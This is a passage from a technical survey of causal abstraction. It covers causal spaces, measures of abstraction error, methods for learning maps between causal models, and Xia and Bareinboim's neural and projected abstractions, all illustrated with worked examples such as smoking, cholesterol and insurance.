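All these accounts assume that each variable has a mechanism. Causal spaces, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, drop this assumption. A causal space has a set of variables, a probability measure P on their joint states, and a causal kernel K_S for every set S of variables. K_S(ω, A) is the probability of the event A after someone sets the variables in S to their values in the state ω. The kernels must satisfy two axioms:

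- K_∅(ω, A) = P(A), so intervening on nothing gives the original probabilities.
- K_S(ω, A ∩ B) = 1_A(ω) · K_S(ω, B) for every event A that concerns only S, where 1_A(ω) is 1 if A holds in ω and 0 otherwise. In other words, the variables in S keep the values that the intervention gives them.

An intervention may also choose the values at random, in which case one averages K_S over the chosen distribution.

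Buchholz and colleagues define the product of two causal spaces by multiplying both their measures and their kernels:

K_{S ∪ S′}((ω, ω′), A × A′) = K_S(ω, A) · K′_S′(ω′, A′).

They prove that neither part of the product has a causal effect on the other. The product of the gas grill and the national economy, for example, is a model of both in which nothing done to the grill affects the economy.

They define a transformation between causal spaces by two maps. The map ρ assigns each variable of the first space to a variable of the second. The channel κ turns states of the first space into states of the second, possibly at random, and computes each new variable only from the variables that ρ assigns to it. The transformation has to meet two conditions:

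- Distributional consistency: applying κ to the first space's measure gives the second's.
- Interventional consistency: for every set S of new variables that ρ reaches, setting their groups in the first space and then applying κ gives the same probabilities as applying κ and then setting S in the second space. This concerns only events about variables that ρ reaches.

The familiar kind of abstraction is the case where κ is a function τ and ρ reaches every high-level variable. Interventional consistency then reads

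K^L_{ρ⁻¹(S)}(ω, τ⁻¹(A)) = K^H_S(τ(ω), A),

where ρ⁻¹(S) contains the low-level variables in the groups of S, and τ⁻¹(A) is the event that τ's result lies in A. This is the two-route condition again, with a kernel in place of each altered set of equations.

Since ρ assigns every low-level variable to a group, this kind of abstraction can't leave out tar. If tar is grouped with cancer, setting that group also changes shortness of breath, and similarly if tar is grouped with shortness of breath. But the definition also covers maps from a smaller space into a larger one, where κ fills in the missing variable at random. Leaving out tar corresponds to a map in this direction.

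### A particle in continuous time

According to Buchholz and colleagues, causal spaces easily represent feedback loops and random processes in continuous time, both of which are difficult for SCMs. Suppose a particle starts at 0 and moves randomly along a line, so that its displacement over t days is normal with mean 0 and variance t. Its position at each moment is a variable. An SCM would need an equation for each position, but time is continuous, so there is no immediately preceding position to compute it from. One could make the whole path an exogenous input and let each position copy it, but then moving the particle at one moment would leave its later positions unchanged.

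A causal space can specify the results of interventions directly. Suppose someone moves the particle to position 5 at the end of day 1. Two days later, its position is normal with mean 5 and variance 2. Its position half a day before the intervention still has mean 0 and variance 0.5. (If someone had merely observed the particle at 5, its expected position half a day earlier would be 2.5.)

This process has a simple abstraction. Group all the moments of each day, up to and including midnight, and let τ keep only the position at midnight. The high-level model is an ordinary SCM:

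Position tomorrow = Position today + noise with variance 1.

An intervention on a whole group sets the particle's entire path for a day, but only its last position affects its later path, so the two models agree. If τ instead kept the average of the positions at noon and midnight, the abstraction would fail. A path that goes from 0 at noon to 10 at midnight has the same average as one that goes from 10 to 0, but the particle continues from 10 in the first case and from 0 in the second.

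Englberger and Dhami can handle variables with continuous values while keeping a mechanism for each variable, so causal spaces aren't necessary for these. Causal spaces have an advantage when there are infinitely many variables, or when there are feedback loops whose equations one would otherwise have to solve.

Causal spaces, however, lose the explicit mechanisms of an SCM. A model with 20 binary variables needs 20 equations as an SCM, but as a causal space it has a kernel for each of about a million sets of variables. The axioms hardly connect these kernels. For example, they allow a space in which X and Y are always 0 without intervention, but setting X to 0 makes Y equal to 1. No finite acyclic SCM behaves like this, because in such a model setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. Checking an abstraction also requires comparing the kernels for every set of high-level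 variables, since there are no mechanisms to check one at a time.

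## Can the map between two given models be learned from data?

Two research groups may each have a causal model of the same system and agree on which variables correspond, but not know how those variables' values correspond. To learn the map, they must search for the τ or α under which the models agree best. Some methods require both models in full, while others require only samples from each. All of them require a way to measure how far a candidate map is from consistency.

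### The error of a map

For an α-abstraction, the error for two sets of high-level variables X and Y compares the two routes under every setting x of X's group:

E(X, Y) = max over x of D(α_Y(P_L(a⁻¹(Y) | do(a⁻¹(X) = x))), P_H(Y | do(X = α_X(x)))).

The abstraction error is the largest E(X, Y) over all pairs of non-empty sets that don't overlap. D is usually the Jensen–Shannon distance. With m for the average of the distributions p and q, it is

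D(p, q) = √(½·Σ p·ln(p/m) + ½·Σ q·ln(q/m)).

Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2023), in *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning*, give an example with two laboratories. In the first one's model, smoking causes tar deposits and tar causes lung cancer. The second one's model contains only smoking and a health index, which we can read as 1 for poor health. Each model gives a 2 × 2 stochastic matrix:

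| Intervention | L: no cancer | L: cancer | H: good health | H: poor health |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No smoking | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Smoking | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Suppose the map matches smoking with smoking and cancer with poor health. In the first row, the average of the two distributions is (0.65, 0.35). The two sums in the formula are 0.168 and 0.129, so the distance is √0.148 ≈ 0.385. The distance in the second row is 0.336, so the error is 0.385.

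Each variable has two values, so there are only four possible maps, and we can compute the error of each.

| Smoking | Cancer | P(poor health) without smoking, by L and H | P(poor health) with smoking, by L and H | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| same | same | 10%, 60% | 34%, 80% | 0.385 |
| same | reversed | 90%, 60% | 66%, 80% | 0.252 |
| reversed | same | 10%, 80% | 34%, 60% | 0.525 |
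| reversed | reversed | 90%, 80% | 66%, 60% | 0.100 |

The last map has by far the smallest error, but it matches smokers with non-smokers and cancer with good health. A search that only minimised the error would return this map.

### Four pairs of routes

The error can also be small because the high-level model contains almost no information. If every high-level variable has only one value, both routes end at that value and the error is 0. Zennaro and colleagues therefore define three more measures, which also use the map in the other direction. These measures go from a high-level value to low-level ones by spreading the probability evenly over all the low-level values that α maps to it.

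| Measure | Interventions start at | Comparison of results at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interventional consistency (the error above) | the low level | the high level |
| Interventional information loss | the low level | the low level |
| Interventional superresolution information loss | the high level | the high level |
| Interventional superresolution consistency | the high level | the low level |

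Information loss is the strictest measure because it is never smaller than any of the others. For the one-valued model of smoking it is 0.32, because mapping back to the detailed model gives a 50% risk of cancer, whereas the risk for non-smokers is 10%. The third measure is the most lenient. In the binary cholesterol model, predicting a 50% risk of heart disease at a total of 1 gives an ordinary error of 0.32, but the third measure is 0 because it averages over the two ways of reaching that total. Zennaro and colleagues acknowledge that spreading the probability evenly may make no physical sense.

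The choice of measure affects which map a search finds. In one of their simulations, the low-level model has twelve variables related to lung cancer, and the high-level model again has only smoking and health, with health computed from coughing and fatigue. They tried every possible map with three versions of the high-level model. The map with the lowest ordinary error, 0.029, gives patients with both symptoms the same health value as patients with neither. This map is hard to interpret, but it made the two models agree closely on how often health has each value.

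Minimising information loss led to a different map, which singles out one of the four combinations of symptoms. Zennaro and colleagues then used each map to replace part of the detailed model when predicting car accidents. The detailed model gave an accident probability of 68% for non-smokers and 77% for smokers. The map with the lowest information loss gave 43% and 68%, and the one with the lowest ordinary error gave 26% and 34%.

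The choice of map also depends on which interventions are tested. Another simulation aimed to predict how the environment affects lung cancer. When the map was chosen to minimize the worst error over all causal relationships in the high-level model, the two models' predictions of this effect differed by about 25 percentage points. The difference fell to about 15 points when the map was chosen by testing only the effects of each variable's direct causes.

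### Why the error can't be checked link by link

Zennaro and colleagues prove that the effect of X on Z can be wrong even when the effects of X on Y and of Y on Z are both right, so it has to be checked separately. For example, let X be a fair coin in the low-level model, let Y copy X, and let Z be 1 exactly when X and Y differ. In the high-level model, Y also copies X, but Z is a separate fair coin. All the maps are identities.

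- Setting X fixes Y at the same value in both models, so the error from X to Y is 0.
- Setting Y leaves Z equal to 1 half the time in both models, so the error from Y to Z is 0.
- Setting X makes Z equal to 0 with certainty in the low-level model, but Z is still a fair coin in the high-level one. The error from X to Z is 0.46.

The failure happens because X also affects Z directly. This is compatible with the category-theoretic result that consistency carries over from single boxes to whole diagrams, because the low-level box for Z has both X and Y as inputs, but the check from Y to Z sets only Y.

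A full check therefore has to cover every pair of sets. With n high-level variables there are 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 ordered pairs, which is 12 for three variables and 57,002 for ten.

### Learning several maps at once

The number of candidate maps grows quickly as well. There are 14 ways to map four values onto two, but more than five million ways to map ten values onto five. In *Jointly Learning Consistent Causal Abstractions Over Multiple Interventional Distributions*, Zennaro, Drávucz and colleagues (2023) use gradient descent instead of searching through all of them. They assume that both models are known, along with which low-level variables belong to which high-level one, so only the value maps have to be learned.

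The method gives every pair of a low-level value v and a high-level value w an adjustable weight W(w, v), and turns the weights into probabilities:

α(w | v) = exp(W(w, v)/T) / Σ_w′ exp(W(w′, v)/T).

When the temperature T is small, nearly all the probability for v goes to one high-level value, so α is almost an ordinary function. The objective is the largest abstraction error over the chosen interventions plus a penalty for high-level values that no low-level value maps to.

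The same value map appears in several comparisons. For instance, the map for tar affects both the error from smoking to tar and the error from tar to cancer. Zennaro and colleagues compared three ways to handle this overlap on four simulated problems, each small enough that they could find the best map by trying every one. In two of the problems, even the best map had an error above 0 (0.13 and 0.21). The table gives the average distance between the entries of the learned and best maps, where sending one value to the wrong place counts as 2.

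| Approach | Distance from the best map | Remaining error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Solve each comparison separately, then combine | 3.25 | 0.50 |
| Solve them in order, keeping earlier maps fixed | 1.45 | 0.28 |
| Solve them all together | 0.85 | 0.24 |

In one of the problems, removing the penalty lowered the error from 0.72 to 0.68, but the distance from the best map rose from 3 to 5. The search had reduced the error by ignoring some high-level values.

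They also applied the method to battery manufacturing. Laboratories in France and Warwick had each measured how the gap setting of a coating machine affects the amount of material on an electrode. The researchers used a learned map to translate the Warwick data and add them to the small French data set. This reduced the mean squared error from 1.86 to 0.22 when they predicted the French results at a gap setting left out of the French training data. Much of this gain came from Warwick measurements at that setting. When the researchers withheld those measurements too, and predicted them along with the French results, the error was 1.22.

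### Learning with less information

Researchers seldom have two complete causal models. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis and colleagues, 2024) uses optimal transport to find a map without them. A transport plan specifies how much probability to move from each low-level state to each high-level state to turn one distribution into the other. Many plans can do this, so the method assigns a penalty to each move and seeks the plan with the lowest total penalty. It handles the distributions from several interventions together. In *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle*, D'Acunto, Zennaro and colleagues (2025) note that the method still requires the causal graphs.

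Massidda and colleagues (2024) consider linear models and linear maps. Given low-level measurements lₖ and high-level measurements hₖ of the same cases, one can choose the matrix T that minimises

Σₖ ‖hₖ − T·lₖ‖².

This requires matched samples, as D'Acunto and colleagues point out, but no interventions. If the two groups measured different patients, the pairs would be arbitrary, and with centred data the estimated coefficients would shrink towards 0.

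D'Acunto and colleagues use only unmatched observational samples and some knowledge of the grouping, without the graphs. To compensate, they assume the semantic embedding principle, which requires that high-level states can be embedded in the low-level model so that abstracting them again gives back the original states. For a linear map Vᵀ, they implement this by requiring VᵀV = I. When the data are Gaussian with mean 0, the high-level covariance matrix Σ_H should then equal VᵀΣ_L V, and they minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the Gaussians with these two covariances.

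A small example shows how much this leaves open. Let A and B be independent low-level variables with variances 1 and 4, and let S be a high-level variable with variance 2.5. If S = v₁A + v₂B, the conditions are

v₁² + v₂² = 1 and v₁² + 4v₂² = 2.5.

They give v₁² = v₂² = ½, so S could be (A + B)/√2, (A − B)/√2, or minus either of these, and all four fit perfectly. The first condition also makes the result depend on the units of S. If someone recorded S in units half as large, its variance would be 10, but no permitted map could produce a variance above 4.

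In simulations with twelve low-level variables and a known grouping, the learned maps made the distributions match closely. The learned coefficients were near the true ones with six high-level variables but often far off with two. D'Acunto and colleagues compared the absolute values of the coefficients, so A − B would count as correct when the truth is A + B.

Another test used brain scans of one adult, with 45 regions at the low level. The method recovered a map to 14 larger regions when the grouping was known. For a map to 8 functional networks, it found the right grouping when little of the grouping was uncertain beforehand, and made some mistakes otherwise. In both cases, the high-level data came from applying a linear map to the low-level data. The test therefore shows that the method can recover such a map if one exists, but not that one would exist between low-level and high-level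 brain data collected independently.

### Maps for changing conditions

A map that fits the data from one population may fail in another. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* therefore seeks a map whose error stays low even in the worst case within a chosen distance of the data. Its method assumes that the graphs, the allowed interventions and ω are known, and that each variable equals a function of its parents plus noise. It first recovers the noise by subtracting the predicted values from the observed ones. It then alternates between changing the noise in both models, within fixed limits, to make the map's error as large as possible, and adjusting the map to reduce that error.

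Let Zᵢ be the table of mismatches after intervention i, and let r_L and r_H be the limits on the changes to the noise. The worst average squared error is then at most the average over i of

(‖Zᵢ‖ + r_L·‖T‖ + r_H)².

The middle term shows that large coefficients in T amplify changes to the low-level noise, so the method tends to avoid them.

The paper's definition requires agreement for every combination of a low-level and a high-level distribution from the chosen sets, so no map can satisfy it if two of the high-level distributions give different results under the same intervention. A uniform transformation needs only some matching high-level distribution for each low-level one. The definition is therefore not quite a compromise between exact and uniform transformations, as the paper presents it. The objective still makes sense as a way to limit errors.

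The paper compares its method with versions of the earlier methods after adding noise to all the test data. One test uses the battery data, and the other maps images of coloured digits to 64 numbers that summarise them.

| Method | Error on battery data | Error on digits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares, two versions | 3,035 and 3,331 | 2,951 and 471 |
| Variant of optimal transport | 357 | 15,349 |
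| Same method without allowance for changes | 320 | 22,201 |
| Robust method, limits set by theory | 297 | 215 |
| Robust method, best limits found | 268 | 48 |

The advantage on the digits is large. On the battery data, the errors of the last four methods varied by about 140 to 170 between runs, so the differences among them are unclear. The test also favours the robust method, because it adds the kind of disturbance the method is designed to handle. In the linear simulations without added noise, the non-robust version was slightly better.

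Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues (2026), in *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions*, apply similar ideas to two models at the same level of detail. In their example, a study in a city has estimated the effect of a respiratory therapy, and doctors want to use it in a rural region where the age distribution and air quality are different. The two populations have the same variables and graph, and researchers know which mechanisms differ. With a single exact map between the populations, they could answer every question about interventions in the rural region at once, but such a map may not exist even if each question can be answered separately.

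When there is no exact map, the method learns an approximate one and uses its error to compute an interval for the rural effect. This works even without data from the rural region if one can bound how much the mechanisms differ. In simulations and on an ecological data set, the intervals contained the true effect when the assumed bound was at least as large as the actual difference. Some intervals were too wide to be informative without an assumption about the direction of the change, but adding that assumption made them several times narrower.

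### Combining partial models

Schooltink and Zennaro allow several detailed models to each describe part of one coarse model. The error of each map then has the same form as before, but covers only the coarse variables that the detailed model describes. In a simulation of their wildlife example, the hunting data set has 2,000 samples and the predator data set has 4,000, and both include deer and squirrels. After adding up the deer species, one can merge the data sets. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and estimated joint distributions of deer and squirrels was 0.34 and 0.77 for the separate data sets, and fell to 0.22 when they were merged.

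Here Schooltink and Zennaro choose the maps in advance, as simple sums, and leave learning them to future work. They show that even if every detailed model is consistent with the coarse one, the coarse model may not be unique. They conjecture that it is unique if at least one detailed model constrains each causal link and each unobserved common cause.

### When several maps fit equally well

A low error is weak evidence for a map if wrong maps can achieve it too. In Méloux and colleagues' tests on simulated systems, the only reliable measures were those that used interventions and also tested the low-level variables that an explanation leaves out. This is a reason for caution about maps learned from observational data alone. The abstraction error uses interventions, but it doesn't intervene on the omitted variables, such as tar in the smoking example.

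Some ambiguities disappear with more experiments. Suppose Y = A + B + noise in the low-level model and Y = √2·S + noise in the high-level model, where S could be either (A + B)/√2 or (A − B)/√2. Setting A and B to 1 gives Y an average of 2 in the low-level model. The high-level model also predicts 2 under the first definition of S, but it predicts 0 under the second.

In other cases, the experiment has to change a variable's causes. Suppose a high-level model distinguishes crimson from scarlet, but both make a bird peck. An experimenter then can't tell from the pecking which shades count as crimson and which as scarlet, but can find out by changing the paint that produces the colour, if the high-level model specifies which colour each paint produces.

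Learning the map sometimes requires setting several variables together. Zennaro and colleagues prove that a map can have no error for the effect of each of two variables on a third and still be wrong about the effect of setting both. For example, a stairwell light might have two switches, each up or down half the time, and be on exactly when the switches differ. Two laboratories have this model, but neither knows whether the other uses 0 and 1 in the same way. Each of the three variables may or may not have its codes reversed, so there are eight possible maps. Setting one switch leaves the light on half the time whatever the codes are, so all eight maps correctly predict its effect on the light. Setting both switches rules out the four maps that reverse the codes of one variable or of all three.

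The other four reverse either no codes or two of them, and no intervention can tell them apart, because reversing two codes leaves the rule for the light unchanged. The same problem arises whenever one can relabel a high-level model's values without changing its response to any intervention. In linear models with noise symmetric around 0, for example, one can reverse the sign of every variable. To choose between such maps, the laboratories need information that connects their measurements directly. If both laboratories recorded the switches and the light at the same moment, a single observation would be enough.

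## Can a high-level model be derived when only the low level is given?

Learning a map between two models helps only if someone has already built the high-level one. In *Neural Causal Abstractions*, Xia and Bareinboim criticize existing definitions as "declarative" because they let researchers check whether H is an abstraction of L, given L, H and τ, but don't produce H. This criticism is slightly too broad, since Rubenstein and colleagues' theorems supply high-level equations for a few kinds of simplification, and causal feature learning builds an aggregate from its effects. But neither is a general procedure, and researchers usually don't have L either, only measurements of its variables.

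### From clusters to equations

Xia and Bareinboim's procedure starts with two choices. The modeller divides the low-level variables into clusters, leaving out any that don't matter, and each cluster becomes a high-level variable. The clusters must not form a cycle. The modeller then sorts the joint values of each cluster into sets, and each set becomes a high-level value. In the nutrition example, carbohydrate, fat and protein form one cluster, and combinations with the same value of 4C + 9F + 4P belong to the same set. These choices determine τ, apart from the names of the variables and values.

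For some choices, no suitable H exists. The abstract invariance condition is meant to rule these out. It requires that if τ(v) = τ(v′) for two low-level states v and v′, then

τ_C(f_C(v, u)) = τ_C(f_C(v′, u)) for every cluster C and every context u,

where f_C computes the equations of C once from the given state, and τ_C translates the result. In other words, low-level values that become the same high-level value must have the same effects. This is stricter than the rule in causal feature learning, which compares only probabilities. In the earlier drug example, where 50% of patients recover with or without treatment, causal feature learning would merge taking the drug with not taking it. The invariance condition forbids this, because the drug makes a difference to every patient.

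Total cholesterol violates the condition because a total of 1 covers both high LDL alone and high HDL alone. The difference D = LDL − HDL satisfies it in this model because it merges only "both low" with "both high", which have the same effect on heart disease in every context.

Once the condition holds, a short algorithm builds H. It keeps L's contexts and their probabilities, and finds each high-level equation much as Massidda and colleagues do for soft interventions. It computes the cluster's equations from any matching low-level values, then translates the result. The condition guarantees that the choice of values makes no difference. For D = 0, heart disease can be computed from (0, 0) or from (1, 1). The high-level equation therefore sets heart disease to 1 if D = 1 and to 0 otherwise, with the same 10% chance of a flip as before. Xia and Bareinboim prove that H then agrees with L at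 all three causal layers.

Taken literally, the condition also excludes good abstractions, because it compares states that differ only in a discarded variable, or in one member of a cluster that affects another. The paper's example of a cancer drug in two doses fails for both reasons. The algorithm works on this example because the paper first substitutes the equations of such variables into the others, and the condition makes sense only after that step.

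### When only data are available

Without L, a researcher can still train a high-level model on low-level data translated by τ. But a model that fits observational data can be wrong about interventions, so *Neural Causal Abstractions* also assumes that the cluster DAG is known. Its method uses neural causal models, which are SCMs whose equations are neural networks that take only the inputs the graph allows.

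To answer a question, the method trains two such models. Both must reproduce the translated data, but one maximizes the answer and the other minimizes it. If the two answers agree, they are correct. Otherwise, the graph and data don't determine the answer, and the method reports a failure. Xia and Bareinboim prove that this method can answer a low-level question about whole clusters exactly when its high-level counterpart is identifiable from the cluster DAG and the translated data.

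In the cancer drug example, whether the effect of treating everyone is identifiable depends on the clusters. Suppose the high-level model merges the two doses and leaves out wealth. In the data, 34% of the patients take both doses, and 85% of these recover. The data don't show how many of the other 66% would recover if they took both doses. The recovery rate if everyone took both could therefore be anywhere from 29%, if none of them would recover, to 95%, if all of them would, so the method reports a failure. If wealth is a high-level variable, this rate is identifiable, and averaging the recovery rates of wealthy patients (90%) and the others (10%) gives the correct 50%.

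The method still needs sets of values that satisfy the invariance condition, and the data alone can't guarantee that they do. If body mass index depended only on protein, 20 grams of protein and 20 grams of carbohydrate would contain the same calories but affect body mass index differently. Xia and Bareinboim prove that without further knowledge of L's equations, the only safe choice is to merge no values. For images, they therefore train one network to turn the pixels into a more convenient code and another to recover the pixels from it. Unless the researcher knows that certain changes, such as rotation, don't matter, this recodes the image without making it coarser.

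They tested the approach on simulated nutrition data with 32 restaurants and 32 dishes, asking how the choice of dish affects the probability of a body mass index of at least 25. The high-level model used two values each for dish, calories and body mass index. Over 1,000 training steps, its largest and smallest answers quickly converged, while those of models trained on the raw or rescaled low-level data did not. Its estimates were also much more accurate, but the researchers gave it an advantage by supplying the sets of values.

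Another test used images of handwritten digits in which 0s are usually red and 5s are usually cyan. Forcing the digit to be 0 should produce 0s of every colour, and asking how a 5 would have looked as a 0 should produce a cyan 0. In the sample images, the model with learned codes came close to both results. An ordinary image generator produced similar images whether the digit was forced to be 0, changed from a 5 to a 0, or only observed to be 0. A neural causal model trained directly on pixels sometimes produced the wrong digit.

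### Treating lost detail as chance

Researchers often want to merge values even when the invariance condition fails or they can't check it. Xia and Bareinboim proposed projected abstractions for this purpose in 2025. The construction has three steps:

- Split each low-level value into its high-level value and the detail that τ discards. For a total cholesterol of 1, the detail is whether HDL or LDL is high.
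- Add the detail to H as an exogenous variable, so that the equation for heart disease can use both the total and the detail.
- Give each possible detail the probability it has in L, conditional on the high-level value and on the variable's parents. (If there are unobserved common causes, the probability also depends on them.)

A hard intervention on H then corresponds to a random choice among low-level interventions. In the binary cholesterol model, a total of 1 is equally likely to come from HDL or LDL on either diet. The intervention do(TC = 1) therefore means raising one of the two, chosen with equal probability, which gives the average risk of 50%.

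Rischel and Weichwald's intervention kernel can express the same idea, but there the modeller chooses the weights, whereas here they come from L.

The drawback is that the answer depends on how common the low-level values are. If HDL differed from the diet with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, do(TC = 1) would give a risk of 35% on one diet and 65% on the other, even though HDL and LDL would affect the heart as before.

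Xia and Bareinboim also considered using the detail each person would have had anyway. But this leaves the detail undefined for someone whose total would otherwise have been 0 or 2, and it adds unobserved common causes.

They state that a projected abstraction agrees with L at all three causal layers if one interprets high-level interventions in this random way. This can't be right in general for counterfactuals. Suppose a person with a total of 1 has heart disease. In H, setting the total to 1 changes nothing, so this person would certainly still have the disease. In L, the random intervention might replace high LDL with high HDL or the reverse, and the probability of disease is 50%.

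Projected abstractions also need a different graph. In Xia and Bareinboim's main example, two insurers offer the same two cheap plans, one with a 90% chance that a claim succeeds and the other with a 10% chance. Among customers with a cheap plan, 80% have the 90% plan at the first insurer but only 20% do at the second. If the high-level model merges the two plans, choosing "cheap" gives a success rate of 74% at the first insurer and 26% at the second. The high-level graph therefore needs an arrow from insurer to claim, although in L the insurer affects the claim only through the plan.

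In general, if X loses relevant detail and X → Y, the cluster DAG needs these additional links:

- Z → Y for every parent Z of X;
- Z ↔ Y and X ↔ Y for every Z that shares an unobserved cause with X;
- Z ↔ Y for every other child Z of X.

This process repeats until nothing changes. The rules resemble those for partial cluster DAGs, because part of X is now an omitted variable. A question is answerable exactly when it is identifiable from the new graph and the translated data.

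In the insurance example, the effect of choosing a cheap plan can still be identified by averaging over the insurers. The success rate is 59.6% if 70% of customers use the first insurer, and 50% if half of them do. (The paper first gives equal shares but uses 70% in this calculation.) If the data record each person's hospital instead of the insurer, and the insurer influences both the hospital and the plan, the rules add a two-headed arrow between plan type and claim. The effect of a cheap plan is then no longer identifiable, although the effect of each separate plan still is.

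An experiment with coloured digits tested whether the extra arrows matter. The digit influenced the colour of an image, a label recorded the colour, and τ reduced the image to light or dark. With more data, errors fell for both a model that used the new graph and one trained on the full images, and the first was more accurate. A model that used the ordinary cluster DAG never learned the right answer.

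Xia and Bareinboim also repeated their image test with much smaller codes. The earlier method worked reasonably well with a 16-dimensional code but failed when the code had only two possible values. A version that samples the missing detail produced good images even from the two-valued code. The code gave it only one bit of information about each image, and it filled in the rest at random from a distribution it had learned.

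### Discovering the high-level variables

All these methods need a person to choose the clusters of variables. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) presents a method that learns the high-level variables from low-level data. The method assumes that low-level variables affect each other only through a small number of hidden factors. For example, if each of three genes affects each of three others, the low-level graph has nine arrows, but a graph with a single factor between the two groups has only six.

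The factors become the high-level variables. The map τ computes each factor from the low-level variables that feed into it, and ω turns a hard intervention on a low-level variable into a change in the equations of the factors that use it. The paper proves that the model of the factors is a uniform transformation of the low-level model. The transformation need not be constructive, because a low-level variable can feed into several factors. This also makes it harder to control a single factor, since fixing all of its inputs may alter other factors that share them.

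To make the factors identifiable, the paper assumes that each has two kinds of anchor: at least one low-level variable that influences no other factor, and at least one that no other factor influences. The researcher doesn't have to know which variables are anchors. If the low-level graph is known, the anchors determine how the factors connect to the low-level variables, up to the numbering of the factors. Learning that graph from data also requires faithfulness, no unobserved common causes and at least two inputs per factor. The factors' values are identifiable only up to an invertible recoding, or up to scale and shift if each factor is a linear function of real-valued inputs. The researcher must also know the number of factors.

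The learning objective is to maximise the average, over the observational and interventional data, of

Σ log p(x_j | values of the parents of X_j),

where the sum covers the variables that the intervention leaves alone. The learned graph also has to be acyclic, contain anchors and have few links.

In simulations with 16 to 128 variables and 3 to 8 factors, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83 when at least one of the two kinds of equations was linear. This is less impressive than it sounds because, in six of the setups, randomly rotating the factors, which mixes them together, still gave scores of 0.58 to 0.70, compared with 0.73 to 0.93 without rotation. When both kinds of equations were non-linear, the correlation was 0.63, although a measure that also detects non-linear relationships gave 0.70 to 0.79.

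The researchers also trained five small neural networks to decide whether numbers up to a million are divisible by 6, and looked for three factors in the 96 hidden neurons. One factor had an average correlation of 0.80 with divisibility by 2. On the non-linear measure, divisibility by 6 scored 0.55 and divisibility by 3 scored 0.32, while irrelevant properties such as divisibility by 7 scored at most 0.14. The low score for 3 might mean that the method missed a step, or that the networks solve the task another way. They left for future work a test of whether intervening on the learned factors changes a network's answers as the high-level model predicts.
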